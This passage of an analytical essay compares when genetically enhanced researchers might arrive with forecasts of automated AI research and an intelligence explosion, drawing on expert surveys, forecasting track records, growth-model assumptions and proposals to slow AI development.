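The top row is an optimistic limit, because couples in 2027 can do little more than choose among a few embryos for an expected gain of a few IQ points. If that counts as genetic enhancement, people may already have used it. Strong enhancement would need something like eggs grown from stem cells, or safe editing of many variants at once. The first strongly enhanced researchers would start work in about 2061 if that became possible in 2035, or in about 2071 if it took until 2045.

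Very able children might begin research at 18 rather than 25, which would make every date seven years earlier. The dates could also be later. A careful programme might make a small change in 2035, watch the children until they were ten, and only then try a larger one. The strongly enhanced group would turn 25 in about 2072.

Forecasts of genetic enhancement are scarce. In the discussion of *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a reader asked how likely genetic engineering for intelligence was to be ubiquitous before 2045 or 2050. The reply, given with very little confidence, was "low", for legal rather than technological reasons.

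If doctors could offer a treatment for adults in 2045, enhanced researchers might be at work a year or two later instead of in 2071. An adult treatment could arrive more than twenty years after an embryo method and still produce the first enhanced researchers. Those researchers could help design the next treatment within a few years, which would make a biological feedback loop much faster. But no such treatment exists, and many of the relevant variants may act only while the brain is growing.

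The same delay slows the feedback loop. With embryo methods, each cycle takes about 26 years. Even if AI needed a whole year for each cycle, it would complete about 26 cycles while one group of children grew up.

### What the AI forecasts are about

Human-level AI, automated AI research and an intelligence explosion are different events, and most published forecasts concern the first two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave an estimate in October 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind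 Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Other forecasts concern AI research itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and has revised its dates several times since. The dates below come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, and from a November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Chan and colleagues, more than twenty researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, published their paper in September.

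| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
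| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Unaided machines outperform people at every possible task | 50% by 2047 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, which has to pass several tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
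| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can do AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028 (tentative) |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

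The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although the events are nearly the same. If machines outperform people at every possible task, they should be able to do every job. Both questions were also about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. The answers change too much with the wording to support a comparison that a decade or two could reverse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that human-level AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives a rough overall probability of 40% by that year. Interpolating between the published points gives about 44% by 2053, when the first children in the table turn 25, and 55% by 2061. These experts' answers therefore imply that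 human-level AI and strong enhancement would be about equally likely to come first if enhancement were available now, and that AI would be slightly more likely to come first if enhancement arrived in 2035.

An intelligence explosion could start well before AI meets the institute's standard, which covers every desk job, including law and accountancy. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. But human-level AI might not lead to an explosion if further progress is hard enough.

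Metaculus's date has a similar problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the robotics test could make Metaculus's definition of AGI harder to meet than automating remote work or research. The definition also omits long independent projects and new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it without being able to do research. Metaculus's forecasters are also probably unusually interested in AI.

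Even a recent survey can leave it unclear what respondents mean. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 when various kinds of AI would arrive. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and 26% said the same of AI that speeds up its own development. Yet 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Some respondents may have counted today's coding agents as self-improvement, while others may have reserved the term for machines that improve themselves without people.

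### From automated research to an explosion

Chan and colleagues base their mid-2028 date on METR's time horizons, which they take to have doubled about every three months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about twelve hours in early 2026. If horizons kept doubling every three months, they would reach about three working years by mid-2028. Doubling every four months would bring them to about eight working months, and doubling every seven months to about one. The forecast would therefore still hold after a modest slowdown, but not after a return to the older seven-month trend. It also assumes that open-ended research is like the tasks METR can measure.

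The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version of its model, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then rise from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same trend would take until about April 2030. The present uplift is hard to measure, but because the model assumes exponential growth, even an extreme error moves the date by only about two years. The date could move far more if that assumption is wrong.

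The group brought its forecasts forward again in November because of METR's study of Anthropic. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. METR was much less sure how much of that acceleration was due to AI. Responding to the revision in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but said he would be surprised if none existed by the end of 2028.

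A Superhuman AI Researcher would be only one condition for an intelligence explosion, although the title of the November update refers to an explosion in 2027. Chan and colleagues calculate what might follow full automation, starting with software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, AI progress reaches ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

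The calculation assumes that the returns to research stay well above 1 and that no other bottleneck appears. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research (a λ of 1.40), which the standard growth model rules out. With λ at 1 and the same returns, the tenfold increase would take almost two years. The increase would not happen at all if a shortage of computing for experiments brought the returns below 1, which it may.

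Older forecasts allowed much more time for this step. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later. If high-level machine intelligence arrived in 2028 and superintelligence took the full thirty years, it would arrive in 2058, shortly before a group conceived in 2035 turned 25.

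### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts in this field have sometimes been much too early, as when Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Recent forecasts that erred have mostly been too late. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. In another 2022 survey, which 80,000 Hours describes, the median superforecaster gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition.

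Near-term forecasts are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of them with the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, and experts did better but were still too slow. Some examples are:

- **Programming:** In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only fifteen problems, so this meant solving five.
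- **Longer tasks:** In spring 2026, the same panel expected AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had even closed.
- **Mathematics:** In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over a thousand expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally confirmed the proof when Todd wrote.
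- **Revenue:** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion in July.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not visibly happened.

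Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that things they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. OpenAI's target of March 2028 was 18 months away in September 2026. If it slipped by a factor of three, the top of Todd's range, the automated researcher would arrive in March 2031, still more than twenty years before a child conceived in 2027 turns 25. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis put human-level AI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away in October 2026, and that he acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention.

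This record is a reason to think that the expert panel's date of 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show what the right date is. Nearly all the scored questions were about benchmarks, sales or well-defined problems. Forecasters could underestimate progress on all of these and still be right that automating every desk job will take decades.

### Five scenarios

The order depends on whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration and on whether strong enhancement arrives early enough to matter.

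| Scenario | What it requires | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Software explosion before an enhanced cohort matures | Automated AI research by about mid-century, returns that stay above 1, and enough computing for experiments | Intelligence explosion |
| AI raises productivity without a lasting acceleration | Ideas get harder faster than machine labour grows, or some human work remains a bottleneck, while strong enhancement proves safe and legal | Enhanced researchers |
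| AI speeds up genetics | AI helps to make eggs, edit DNA or treat adults, and regulators allow trials | Still the explosion, unless AI progress stalls or an adult treatment works soon |
| Deliberate slowing of AI | Governments and companies hold AI back for decades, and a genetic programme uses the time | Enhanced researchers, if the slowdown lasts |
| Neither | AI progress levels off, and side effects or laws keep enhancement small | Nothing that resembles an explosion or strong enhancement |

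Genetically enhanced people could arrive before an intelligence explosion and still find that machines do most of the research. Suppose AI fully automates its own research in 2028, but the returns are only 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Progress would keep slowing, but by 2061, when people conceived in 2035 turn 25, AI would still be about 350 times as efficient as in 2028. The enhanced researchers would join an enormous machine workforce, and their value would depend on whether they could do anything the machines couldn't.

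AI could speed up the work needed before the first enhanced children are born, but they would still take as long to grow up. If AI brought strong enhancement forward from 2045 to 2030, the first enhanced researchers would start work in about 2056 instead of 2071. Chan and colleagues also expect AI to learn more slowly in biology than in AI research, because experiments in biology are slower, more expensive and less precise. An AI system good enough to transform genetics would therefore probably have transformed AI research already. The main exception is a treatment that enhances adults, which AI might help develop within a few years and which would avoid the wait for children to grow up.

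### How long a slowdown would have to last

The calls in 2026 to slow AI development were mainly about safety, but a long enough slowdown could also allow genetic enhancement to come before an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider safety requirements for further development, limits on how fast capabilities may rise, and ways to verify international agreements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions monthly speed limits and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive has published a second essay on pacing AI, and that OpenAI has suggested a measure of its models' progress that could help with pacing.

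These proposals aim to slow AI progress or make it conditional, but not to delay an intelligence explosion by decades. If an explosion would otherwise start in 2028, a two-year pause would move it to 2030, and halving the pace of progress from the start of 2027 would delay it by only about a year. Delaying it until people conceived in 2035 turned 25 would mean spreading one year of expected progress over about 34 years.

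A pause without a fixed end could last longer. thezvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wants one until alignment and security are in much better shape, which might take a few years or several decades. In the Cybernews survey, almost 40% of the researchers wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly, but far fewer people would support stopping for a generation. A slowdown would also mean less help from AI for geneticists, unless the rules treated medical uses differently.

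Most of the short forecasts leave such policies out. The AI Futures Project explained in August that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. So someone who accepts its 2027 forecast could still expect a later date if they think a slowdown is likely.

### Evidence that could change the odds

Some of the most useful evidence could arrive within a few years. If AI companies automated nearly all of their research and progress kept speeding up for another year or two without faster growth in computing power, a software explosion would become much more likely. If the pace instead jumped to two or three times its old level and stayed there, that would be evidence of higher productivity without a lasting acceleration.

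Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 can derive general relativity. Success would make it less likely that the hardest ideas in AI research still depend on people. Failure would be weaker evidence that they do, because a system trained on so little text might be worse than current models in other ways.

On the genetic side, reliable human eggs from stem cells would make a strong single round of selection possible, and healthy monkeys born after several rounds would make iterated selection look much more realistic. Neither result would produce researchers before about the middle of the century. A safe treatment that made adult monkeys much better at learning would change the odds far more, because it could remove the 26-year wait.
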